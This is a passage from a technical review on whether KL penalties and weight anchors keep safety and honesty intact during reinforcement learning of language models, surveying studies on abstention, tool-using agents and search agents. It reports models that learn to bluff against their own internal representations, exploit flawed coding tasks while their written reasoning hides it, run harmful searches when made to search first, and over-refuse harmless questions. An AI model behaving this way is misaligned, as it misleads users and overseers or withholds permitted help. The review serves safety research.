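The exact method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that using several models to represent the plausible hypotheses could be a useful start. But where a mistake could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. They also expect any such limit to hold back an agent whose best strategies look nothing like human behaviour. In capability RL, people would also have to answer the agent's requests for help. A run that samples a million responses and asks for help in 1% of them would send people 10,000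 questions.

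## Do honesty and abstention survive anchored training?

Capability RL can make a model much less likely to say that it doesn't know an answer, even with a KL penalty. A mathematics reward usually gives no credit for "I don't know", so training discourages that answer on the training prompts, and the small KL penalties in common use do little to prevent this. There is less evidence on whether anchored models keep saying what they believe or giving reasoning that matches their actions.

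### Three meanings of honesty

The word "honesty" covers several dispositions, and a model can have one without the others.

- Sincerity is stating what the model believes. A model is insincere if its internal activations represent a claim as false and it asserts the claim anyway.
- Abstention is admitting ignorance. A model that invents an answer to an unanswerable question fails here even if it has no contrary belief.
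- Faithful reasoning is written reasoning that matches what the model goes on to do.

Papers often call abstention "refusal", but it differs from refusing a harmful request, where the model may know the answer and withhold it. A KL penalty on mathematics prompts covers abstention, since a model can say "I don't know" to any mathematics problem, but it doesn't cover harmful requests. However, the reward on mathematics prompts directly discourages abstention.

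### Why a correctness reward favours guessing

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model with probability p of answering correctly gets an average reward of p by answering and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing therefore gets more reward on average, even when p is 1%. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, credit Kalai and colleagues (2025) with the argument that such scoring rewards confident guessing over honest abstention.

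One remedy is to penalize errors and set a separate reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward c for "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is greater than c only if p is above (1 + c)/2. When c is 0, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When c is 0.5, the threshold is 75%.

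A KL penalty could in principle protect abstention without changing the reward. If training can change how often the model answers a question but not how often its answers are right, the closed-form optimum multiplies the odds of answering by exp(p/β). The table shows how often the optimal policy answers when the reference model abstains 90% of the time.

| Chance that an answer is right | Answers at β = 0.04 | Answers at β = 0.001 |
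|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 99.96% |
| 5% | 28% | over 99.99% |
| 20% | 94% | over 99.99% |

At β = 0.04, the KL penalty preserves most of the reference model's abstention on questions it has almost no chance of answering correctly, but at β = 0.001 the optimal policy guesses on almost every question. In theory, abstention on questions with no correct answer should not change, because every response to them earns the same reward. But a model that learns to attempt every hard problem may attempt these too.

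### Unanswerable questions after RL

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that models became less likely to abstain after this kind of training. The study trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using PPO, an older RL algorithm, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but on these problems that reply received no reward.

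After training, abstention fell in all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions tested. The sets were 600 word problems (UMWP), 1,032 factual questions (SelfAware) and 246 competition problems that a language model had made unsolvable, for instance by removing a necessary number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. Nine of the twelve final abstention rates were 2% or lower.

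The KL penalty was present in these runs and did not prevent the loss of abstention. Shi and colleagues did not test training without it, so it may have helped a little, but its small size suggests otherwise. Moving from 30% abstention to none on a question adds at most ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, to the KL divergence if nothing else changes. At β = 0.001, this reduces the reward by at most 0.00036 of the reward for a correct answer, which the model recovers if guessing raises its success rate by 0.04 percentage points. The starting model was also a poor anchor for abstention because it already failed to abstain on 70% of the UMWP problems.

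Changing the training data worked much better. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table compares the two instruction-tuned models after RL with and without this change.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, standard RL | Qwen2.5-7B, 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B, standard RL | Llama-3.1-8B, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
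| UMWP, abstained | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| SelfAware, abstained | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Altered competition problems, abstained | 2% | 90% | 0% | 75% |
| GSM8K, correct | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| MATH-500, correct | 72% | 72% | 43% | 40% |

The smallest model did not abstain reliably until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Some of the lost accuracy may come from abstaining on solvable problems, because about 13% of the altered problems failed a manual quality check. The SelfAware result is also hard to interpret because the tests included no answerable factual questions. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%.

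*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses a reward that discourages blanket abstention by penalising "I don't know" on solvable problems. On unanswerable problems, the reward gives partial credit for abstaining and a further 0.7 for correctly identifying the missing information.

### Penalties for errors can silence a model

Penalizing wrong answers can also push a model into abstaining on everything, and a KL penalty may not prevent this. Che and colleagues study a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A rational agent would answer when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% at λ = 3, but a model trained by gradient steps can end up far from this rule.

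Let σ be the probability that the model answers, v the corresponding logit, and v₀ the reference's logit. The penalty pulls v back towards the reference with a force of

β × σ(1 − σ) × (v₀ − v).

The reward's push on v contains the same factor, σ(1 − σ), which shrinks to zero as the model stops answering. If the reference answers 88% of questions, the anchor's pull is 0.50β when the policy answers half of them, 0.065β at 1% and 0.009β at 0.1%. The anchor therefore has almost no effect when the model has nearly stopped answering, which is when it is most needed. The reward's push toward answering questions the model could solve is also weak by then, because the model rarely attempts them.

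The collapse into always abstaining happens only if answering every question would lose points on average and the questions share the parameters that control whether the model answers. If the probability of answering could be adjusted separately for each question, training would approach the right choice on nearly all of them as the KL coefficient β shrinks. During a collapse, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which can be mistaken for progress in the training log.

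In live tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scoring rule led the model to stop answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered from this problem. The theorems cover simplified policies, and Che and colleagues say that they don't cover a generic Transformer, so the experiments are better evidence that the problem can occur in language models.

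GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when only one response in a group gives an answer, the penalty for a wrong answer is exactly as large as the reward for a correct one, whatever the value of λ. The effective confidence threshold for answering therefore moves to 50% once answers are rare, even if the developers intended 75%.

Che and colleagues propose requiring the model to answer every question during training and report its confidence, and rewarding it for accurate confidence. Developers would then withhold low-confidence answers after training. Because the model cannot abstain during training, the reward cannot push its abstention rate to an extreme. Their analysis also suggests that averaging the divergence over the reference model's responses, instead of the policy's, would keep the answer rate from falling to zero.

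### Drift and trustworthiness in released models

Kini and colleagues measured abstention and drift in released models but did not vary a KL penalty. They compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned baselines on harmful requests, toxic language, stereotyping, ethical judgement, privacy, and questions about recent events. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and had learned to reason through SFT on written reasoning, RL, or distillation from a stronger model.

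The recent-events test includes questions from August to December 2025, after every model's training data ended, so a well-calibrated model should often abstain. The table shows abstention on those questions alongside divergence from the instruction-tuned baseline.

| Route to reasoning | KL divergence (nats) | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned baseline | – | 24.5% |
| RL | 8.5 | 16.7% |
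| Distillation | 12.3 | 8.2% |
| SFT | 294.3 | 77.4% |

Larger divergence did not consistently mean less abstention. The SFT models moved furthest and abstained most, but they also declined 73.6% of questions about 2023, which their training data covered. They had become less willing to answer in general rather than better at recognising what they didn't know. The RL model moved less than ordinary instruction tuning had moved the pretrained model (13.4 nats), yet abstention after RL was about a third lower than in the baseline. These comparisons are approximate because each divergence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the abstention rates are averages over several model sizes.

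The ethics results allow a more closely matched comparison because Kini and colleagues also published scores for each 1.5-billion-parameter model. They asked each model whether the behaviour in short everyday scenarios was wrong.

| Model | KL divergence (nats) | Declined to judge | Correct when it judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned baseline | – | 0% | 68.0% |
| RL | 19.3 | 46.4% | 72.0% |
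| Distillation | 26.6 | 49.8% | 66.7% |
| SFT | 409.6 | 100% | – |

Here the models with larger divergences did behave worse, refusing harmless questions more often. The models ranked in the same order by divergence when the prompt told them to disregard morality, with values from 22.6 to 430.4 nats. However, adding five worked examples to the ordinary prompt cut the SFT model's refusals from 100% to zero, so much of the effect may come from trouble with the task format rather than excessive caution.

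Stereotyping is an exception to this pattern. Under neutral prompts, it increased most after RL, from 4.9% of responses to 14.4%, although the SFT model had drifted furthest on every type of prompt where the researchers measured divergence. A very large divergence is a good reason to test a model carefully, but a small one is weak evidence that the model is still honest.

### Statements that contradict what a model represents

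Abstention tests can't show whether a model says what it believes, because a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses a logic task that separates mistakes from dishonest answers. A 3-billion-parameter model received facts, rules and a goal, and had to say whether the goal followed. It earned a reward of b for claiming that the goal followed, even without a proof. It earned r for saying that the goal didn't follow, but only if it also correctly listed everything that did.

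When the goal doesn't follow, the false claim always earns b. If the model's lists are correct with probability p, the honest answer earns pr on average, so bluffing earns more whenever pr is less than b. No run that started with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost every time. Most runs that started below 1 did, but honesty could recover if the model got better at writing lists quickly enough. At a starting ratio of 0.95, all four runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers. In four control runs, the honest answer was rewarded at random at the same initial rate, so writing better lists earned nothing extra, and all four ended with the model bluffing almost every time.

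Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe before RL. On the easier version of the task, it could still recover the correct answer from the activations of a model that had learned to bluff, so the model still represented the truth even though its statements no longer reflected it. These experiments varied the reward, not a KL penalty. A penalty would probably slow the spread of bluffing, but it would also slow the improvement that lets honest answers earn reward, so its net effect is hard to predict.

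### Reasoning that does not match actions

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published preliminary results from RL runs in which models learned to exploit flawed coding tasks despite instructions not to. Models trained with a KL penalty still learned to exploit the tasks, and their written reasoning reflected this less than the reasoning of models trained without the penalty. The result held across three runs of one model and a single run of another, and the researchers are unsure how far it applies to commercial training.

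The KL penalty measures how probable a text is under the reference model, not whether the text is true. When the reference model describes an ordinary attempt to solve a problem, the description may be accurate because the model then makes that attempt. If the trained policy writes the same description but does something else, the description is false, but the penalty on those words is just as low.

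## Does a chat-trained reference protect an agent that acts through tools?

A reference model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may not refuse them when it can search, click or run commands. If it doesn't, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to behaviour that was already unsafe. Recent models refuse less often when they have tools, and search agents trained with a small KL penalty ran more harmful searches than the models they started from.

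### Refusing in words and refusing to act

Chat safety training teaches a model how to reply to a person. An agent also writes search queries, code and tool calls, and chat training may include few examples of harmful ones. Without such examples, the training probably does little to make harmful actions less likely. Cohen and colleagues describe how imitators are uncertain in new situations, and that uncertainty applies here too.

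Suppose a reference model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time in chat, but runs the matching search 60% of the time when it works as a search agent. A policy identical to the reference would behave the same way, and because its KL divergence from the reference is zero, it would incur no penalty at any value of β.

The penalty also does little to prevent further decline. If RL raises the rate from 60% to 90%, the divergence on that choice is only 0.23 nats, far less than if RL made a rare decision certain.

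An agent can therefore be unsafe because its reference was never safe with tools, because RL made it worse, or both. A stronger KL penalty might limit the damage from RL, but only a better reference can fix the first problem. Developers can't tell the two causes apart by comparing the finished agent with the chat model's refusal scores, so they also have to test the reference with tools.

### The same models with and without tools

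Researchers had noticed the gap by 2024, when Kumar, Lau and colleagues published *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*. The gap persists in newer models. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 multimodal models, which accept both images and text, the newest dating from April 2026.

Each model received harmful requests paired with images, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The model answered directly in one condition, and in the other could first use tools to crop the image, label its contents, read any text in it or run code on it. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal, and agreed with human judges on 97% of a sample of 100. The table gives, for some of the models, the percentage of harmful requests they failed to refuse, averaged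 over three benchmarks.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 16.8 | +2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 18.1 | +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 25.5 | +4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1 | 31.4 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.5 | 36.9 | +8.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6 | 41.0 | +10.4 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7 | 51.3 | +12.6 |

All 11 models refused less often with tools on all three benchmarks, and the average failure rate rose by 5.7 points. Both conditions use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the gap. If developers used GLM-5V-Turbo as the reference for an agent with these tools, a policy that stayed identical to it would fail to refuse about 51% of such requests, although developers who had tested it only without tools would have expected 39%.

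Takehi and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Shorter, less structured instructions produced almost the same gap. So did a fake cropping tool that returned the original image unchanged, which suggests that calling a tool matters more than what the tool returns. The failure rate also rose from 33.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.2% for Google's own agentic version of it, whose tools the researchers couldn't control.

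Among requests a model had refused without tools, failures became more common as it made more tool calls. Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results bury the harmful request under other text. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because a model that is about to refuse has no reason to call tools. But repeating the original request and image just before the final answer made the models refuse more often, which supports their explanation.

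Tools also changed how refusals began. Without tools, 56% of successful refusals opened by declining outright and 26% by raising a safety concern. With tools, 52% opened by describing the image. Since refusal in chat models often depends on the first few tokens, a response that begins with a description may be easier to continue into a harmful answer.

These tools mostly help a model look at an image, and the harm is in the written answer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) instead tested harmful actions, using AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tool tasks with similar harmless ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no tasks when they had neither an instruction to check for safety nor a tool for refusing. With both added and the weights unchanged, they refused 92% and 91% of the harmful tasks, but also 19% and 24% of the harmless ones.

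The refusal count of zero probably understates how cautious GPT-5 was. Its harm score, which measures how much of the harmful tasks it completed, was only 0.11, while it scored 0.68 on the harmless versions. It must have declined or abandoned many harmful tasks without being counted as refusing. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07 with the additions, so the change for that model was real. The same weights can therefore make a safe or an unsafe reference, depending on the instructions and tools in the prompt.

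### Search agents trained with a KL penalty

The most direct evidence on RL comes from Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models (7B, 14B and 32B) and a Llama 3.2 model (3B) to answer factual questions by searching either a copy of Wikipedia or the web. A correct, properly formatted answer earned a reward of 1, and wrong answers earned up to 0.3 for format and for finding a passage that contained the answer.

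The researchers used PPO and GRPO, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. The penalty covered only text the model wrote, not the search results. The training questions were harmless, so the penalty never measured how the policy handled harmful requests.

They then gave the models 871 harmful requests. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how firmly it refused and how safe its content was. It scored each search query separately. In a check on 100 requests, its scores correlated well with those of human raters, who were slightly harsher.

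In ordinary use, the trained models still appeared to refuse. With Wikipedia search, the average refusal score rose from 91.8 before RL to 92.5 after it for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. With web search, however, Qwen's score fell from 95.8 to 91.1. When the trained Qwen model refused, it often turned the request into a harmless search, for example about the legal consequences of a crime.

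A model could score high on refusal and still make unsafe searches. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for search safety. The search score averages over the queries a model actually made, so it excludes requests where the model didn't search. Still, an evaluation of only the final text would have missed the unsafe queries.

### Searching before refusing

Yang and colleagues next made the models search before they could refuse, either by giving a short instruction or by supplying the first words of the response. Any user could give the instruction, but supplying the first words requires more control over the system. The table shows the search safety scores behind the paper's main results.

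| Model and condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| After RL, ordinary use | 72.3 | 37.5 |
| After RL, made to search first | 22.7 | 11.4 |
| Before RL, made to search first | 37.0 | 22.5 |

Search safety fell by 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama. The abstract describes these as falls relative to the instruction-tuned models, but they match the difference between the first two rows, which are both for models after RL. The instruction-tuned models were already unsafe when made to search first, scoring 37.0 and 22.5, and RL lowered those scores by about 14 and 11 more points.

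Even those gaps may overstate the damage from RL, because the second row comes from the version of the test that harmed each model most. Qwen's scores in the other four versions ranged from 28.8 to 46.0. The last row comes from a separate experiment that may have used a different version. But the trained Qwen models scored lower than their starting models at each of the first five searches in a response, and GRPO did more damage than PPO. The researchers trained each of their 16 combinations of model, algorithm and search system only once.

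The agents were unsafe both because the chat-trained models were poor references for this situation and because RL made them less safe. Holding the policy exactly at the reference would have prevented the damage from RL but left the search safety score below 40 out of 100.

Before RL, a model made to search first often chose a safer query and stopped. After RL, it was more likely to follow a harmful query with more specific ones until it found an answer. Supplying a refusal sentence before the search didn't prevent this. Qwen's refusal score stayed at 92.5, helped by the supplied sentence, but its search safety was 46.0 and the safety of its answers fell from 89.5 to 70.9. Protecting the opening words of a refusal would therefore not be enough for an agent that can still act after writing them.

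A plausible explanation is that RL on factual questions rewards the model for searching for what the user asked, since a query that closely matches the question usually helps to answer it. When the request is harmful, the same habit produces a harmful query. Over 200 steps of GRPO, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while search safety fell.

The KL penalty does little to discourage this habit. At β = 0.001, even a change of 0.5 nats per search would reduce the reward by only 0.0005 of its full value, so a small gain in accuracy easily outweighs the penalty. Yang and colleagues report no comparison with β = 0, so we can't tell from their main runs whether this weak penalty helped at all.

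### A penalty based on internal activations

To look for the change inside the models, Yang and colleagues recorded the instruction-tuned models' activations as the models began a search. They averaged the activations within each of two groups of searches and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. For Llama, the groups were harmful and harmless requests. For Qwen, both groups were harmful requests, but in one the researchers made the model search first, and in the other it chose a harmless search by itself.

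Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations raised the safety score of the models' searches from 36.1 to 64.5 for Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 for Llama, and subtracting it lowered the score. During RL, the models' activations moved towards the harmful end of this direction, to about 2.5 times as far as before training.

The direction's meaning is less clear. The researchers define its positive end by the harmful searches, yet adding the direction made searches safer. It may partly represent the model's recognition that a request is harmful, which could make the model more cautious. The experiments show that the direction affects search safety, but not that the shift along it caused the damage.

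The researchers then used the direction to change the reward:

1. Before RL, they calculate the direction from the instruction-tuned model and keep a frozen copy of that model.
2. During RL on ordinary questions, they feed the policy's text into the frozen copy, stopping at the point where a search begins.
3. They measure how strongly the frozen copy's activation points towards the harmful end of the direction, counting negative values as zero.
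4. They subtract 16 times that value from the reward.

This penalty targets changes related to harmful searches, whereas the KL penalty treats all changes alike. The targeted penalty also adds some information about harmful requests to training on harmless ones, which the earlier toy model lacked.

With the KL penalty, search safety after 200 steps returned to roughly its original low level. It was 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, slightly above the instruction-tuned models' 37.0 and 22.5. Llama's refusal score on the same test was 74.8, down from 79.2 before RL. The penalty had little effect on question-answering accuracy and added 0.3% to the computation.

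The penalty acted on only about 10% of Qwen's harmless training searches and 14% of Llama's. For Qwen, almost all of the penalized searches came in the first 50 steps. Adding 8,000 harmful requests to the training data did not improve results further, and training only on harmful requests taught the model to stop searching or to write meaningless queries.

As a control, Yang and colleagues replaced the direction with a random one, and search safety didn't recover. But the random direction never produced a penalty on any of about 30,000 searches, so the control was effectively a run without the activation penalty. It can't rule out that some other active penalty would work equally well. The runs with the activation penalty used a KL coefficient of 0.01, ten times higher than in the main experiments. If the control used the same coefficient, its result suggests that a KL penalty of that strength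 wasn't enough by itself to restore search safety.

The researchers tested the method against the same trick they had used to find the problem. An attacker who knew about the penalty might find a different way around it, and it's unknown whether the method would work for code or other tools.

### Learning tool use from demonstrations

Developers often teach a model to use tools by SFT before starting RL, which can make the reference model less safe before any KL penalty applies. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained several models for one pass on harmless demonstrations of web navigation or coding. They tested the web agents on 63 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods, and the coding agents on about 2,000 risky programming tasks.

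| Model and task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
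| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after SFT. Part of the rise, especially on the web, probably reflects greater skill. Before SFT, the web agents completed at most 5.5% of the harmless tasks, so they may have failed many harmful tasks because they lacked the skill to complete them. Qwen's refusals on the web rose from about two tasks to eight, while its harmful completions quadrupled.

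Llama's coding results are harder to explain by improved skill. The model completed the same share of harmless tasks before and after SFT, but the share of harmful tasks it completed rose by 23 points and refusals nearly disappeared. The harmless and harmful coding tests are quite different, though, so some relevant skill could still have improved.

Before SFT, GLM and Qwen refused only 3% of the harmful web tasks, which shows how poorly chat training can carry over to tool use. The web agents' standard instructions told them to try not to reject the user's demands, so the refusal rates might have been higher with a neutral prompt. But an RL environment could include the same kind of instruction, and the KL penalty would then measure divergence from a reference model given that instruction too.

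The fine-tuned models kept some of the information they needed to refuse. Hahm and colleagues found that the activations of these agents still distinguished explicitly harmful words. They then ran an automatic search for a sentence that, placed at the start of each response, would encourage refusal without blocking harmless tasks. With the best sentence, the Llama web agent refused 79.4% of the harmful tasks, compared with 14.3% when an optimised sentence was placed at the end of the user's request.

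As with SFT on reasoning, a developer who used one of these agents as the reference would anchor to a model that SFT had already made less safe. The original chat model would be a poor reference for tool use because it almost never succeeds at the web tasks. A strong penalty would therefore push the policy towards failing at them, as well as towards a few more refusals.

### Training refusal as an action

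Agarwal and colleagues' method, MOSAIC, trains models to refuse while using tools. At each step, the model writes a plan, can add an explicit safety check, and then calls a tool, gives an answer or refuses. Refusing is itself a tool call that ends the task, so the model can choose it at any step, including after a tool returns something suspicious.

The training tasks came from Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 harmful, harmless and mixed tasks. Some contain prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in the user's request or in a tool's output. The model attempted each task four times, and GPT-4o compared the attempts in pairs. An attempt earned 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie. It also gained points for correct format and lost points for length. Comparing attempts lets GPT-4o rank an immediate refusal above an attempt that follows a harmful instruction for several steps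 before stopping.

The table shows the models' results on AgentHarm, which wasn't part of their training. The last column shows how often injections placed in the user's prompt succeeded on Agent Security Bench, another benchmark not used in training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
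| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |

Qwen2.5 improved most. Its harm score halved with little increase in unnecessary refusals, although it completed fewer harmless tasks on Agent Security Bench (84%, down from 90%). Phi-4, by contrast, refused fewer harmful tasks and became more vulnerable to injections. It had previously refused 43% of harmless tasks, and the judge was instructed to prefer helpfulness in borderline cases. The method therefore adjusts the balance between caution and usefulness, and doesn't make every model safer.

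The explicit safety check seems to matter. Qwen2.5 trained without it refused only 59% of harmful tasks, even though it still had the refusal tool. Scoring each attempt separately instead of in pairs gave a refusal rate of 79%. Both results come from a single model, and Qwen3 used the check on only 0.1% of its turns, so not every model needs a separate check to refuse.

MOSAIC trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001. The search experiments by Yang and colleagues used the same model and coefficient. Search training made the model less safe, while MOSAIC made it safer. The studies used different tests, so the sizes of the two changes aren't comparable. But a KL penalty of this strength did not prevent the training data and reward from making the model either more or less safe.

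### What a suitable reference would need to have learned

A reference model for agentic RL would need safety training in the setting where the agent will work, with similar instructions, tools and formats. That training would have to teach the model to avoid harmful actions as well as to write refusals. For a search agent, harmful queries would have to be unlikely even when the user asks it to search immediately.

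The training would also have to cover decisions in the middle of a task. Some examples should begin after a harmful search or command has already run, and show the model stopping there. Others should place many tool results between the request and the decision, or put a malicious instruction inside a result. A model that has only learned to refuse at the beginning may not reliably stop later.

Harmless tasks with the same tools are just as necessary. If the untrained Phi-4 were the reference, the penalty would tend to preserve its refusal of 43% of harmless tasks. Pairs of tasks that use the same tools and differ only in intent, as in AgentHarm, would help train the model to judge the purpose of an action instead of avoiding the tool. The reference also has to be reasonably good at the tasks, or RL will have to move the model far from it to succeed.

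Developers who teach tool use by SFT could mix these examples into the demonstrations and save the resulting model as the reference. Before starting RL, they would need to test it with tools, including in cases where it must act before it can refuse. The RL prompts would also have to include harmful tool tasks so that the KL penalty applies to them. None of these studies ran capability RL from such a reference at several values of β, so it is unknown how much of its safety would survive.

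## Is it better to anchor the weights than the outputs?

Anchoring the weights limits change on every prompt, including harmful requests that never appear in training, which is a clear advantage over a KL penalty. But a plain weight anchor doesn't distinguish a change that damages refusal from one that teaches mathematics, so it protects safety mainly by holding back learning. Methods that add information about safety can be more selective, although researchers have mostly tested them in supervised fine-tuning.

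### Ways to anchor the weights

Let θ be the model's weights and θ_ref the weights of the safety-trained reference. The simplest anchor is a penalty on the squared distance between them,

λ‖θ − θ_ref‖² = λ Σ (θ_i − θ_ref,i)²,

where the sum runs over all the weights and λ sets the strength.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a 2017 method for networks that learn one task after another, gives some weights more protection than others:

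λ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_ref,i)².

F_i is an estimate of the Fisher information for weight i. It is large when a small change to that weight noticeably alters the model's outputs on a chosen set of examples. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026), which tries both penalties on a retrieval model, computes F_i on a pool of anchor examples. Developers would put harmful requests in that pool to preserve the model's refusals.

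Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the correction has rank at most r, and r is often 16 or less. This restricts the structure of the correction but not its size.

Two other methods act after training. Safe LoRA projects a finished LoRA update onto directions associated with alignment. Weight averaging mixes the two sets of weights,

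θ_avg = (1 − a)θ_ref + aθ_trained,

with a between 0 and 1.

| Method | What it needs to know about safety |
|---|---|
| Squared distance | The safety-trained weights |
| EWC | The safety-trained weights and examples of the behaviour to protect |
| LoRA | Only the safety-trained weights it starts from |
| Safe LoRA | The weights of an aligned model and of an unaligned counterpart |
| Weight averaging | The safety-trained weights, and a safety test for choosing a |

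### Prompts absent from training

A KL penalty depends on the prompts in the training set, but the distance between two sets of weights doesn't. If that distance is zero, the two models behave identically on every prompt.

In the toy model with one mathematics problem and one harmful request, moving the weights 5 units at right angles to the mathematics feature vector can cut refusal from 95% to 26% without adding any KL penalty, but it adds 25λ to the squared-distance penalty. The refusal logit in this model can never change by more than the distance moved. Keeping the weights within 1 unit of the reference therefore guarantees a refusal rate of at least 87% on any request the reference refuses 95% of the time, including requests the developers didn't think of. But the same limit applies to mathematics, where the success rate could rise only from 20% to 40.5%.

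The plain anchor does no better than the KL penalty when the reward causes the damage. The mathematics reward pushes the weights along φ_m, and the anchor pulls them back along the same line. At a success rate of 93%, refusal is therefore 63% under either penalty. The anchor protects better than the KL penalty only against movement that the reward doesn't cause, such as noise in the updates.

EWC could do better, because its pool of examples can include the harmful request. With the complete Fisher matrix, a strong penalty would keep the refusal logit fixed and let the mathematics logit rise by 4. But that matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store for a language model. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal and treats each weight separately.

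This shortcut can remove the benefit. Suppose the toy model has two weights, with φ_m = (1, 0) and φ_h = (−0.6, 0.8). The update (4, 3) teaches mathematics without harming refusal, because the change in the second weight cancels the first's effect on refusal. The diagonal penalty penalises each change separately, ignoring this cancellation, so the second weight never moves and refusal falls as before. If a single weight controlled refusal, the diagonal penalty would protect it perfectly. How well EWC works therefore depends partly on how the network stores the behaviour.

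### A bound on the change in safety

Latif and colleagues turn the argument for weight anchoring into a bound. Suppose the unsafe rate can change by at most L for each unit of distance in weight space. Then

|change in unsafe rate| ≤ L‖θ − θ_ref‖.

Their anchor, called anchored weight decay, limits the distance by pulling the weights part of the way back at every step:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + αĝ_t − αλ(θ_t − θ_ref),

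where α is the learning rate and ĝ_t is the update direction. If ĝ_t is never longer than Γ and αλ is at most 1, the distance after T steps is at most

Γ[1 − (1 − αλ)^T]/λ.

This never exceeds Γ/λ, however long training lasts. Without the anchor, the limit is αΓT, which keeps growing.

In the experiment, α was 0.0005 and λ was 10, so the anchor removed 0.5% of the accumulated distance at each step. After 150 steps, the limit on that distance is 0.053Γ with the anchor and 0.075Γ without it, a reduction of only 30%. The anchor matters more in long runs. After 2,300 steps, the length of the largest Olmo 3.1 run, the limit would be 0.1Γ with the anchor and 1.15Γ without it.

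The bound limits improvement as much as harm. Latif and colleagues describe it as a statement about staying close to the starting model, not a safety certificate. They didn't estimate L or Γ, and L could be so large that the bound rules out nothing. Raising λ above 2/α, or 4,000 in their set-up, makes the process unstable because each correction overshoots the reference by more than the original distance.

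### An anchor during safety training

The same researchers tested their anchor while trying to make VibeThinker-3B safer. They trained it with evolution strategies (ES), a method that doesn't use gradients. At each step, ES makes 30 copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, scores each copy's responses, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well. The reward favoured refusing 15 harmful requests and helping with 15 harmless ones.

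The two runs differed only in whether they used the anchor. The comparison also includes the GRPO run already described, which used a KL penalty (β = 0.04). The researchers tested each model on 200 new harmful requests, with eight responses per request and without the safety instructions used in training.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Change in points (95% interval) | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
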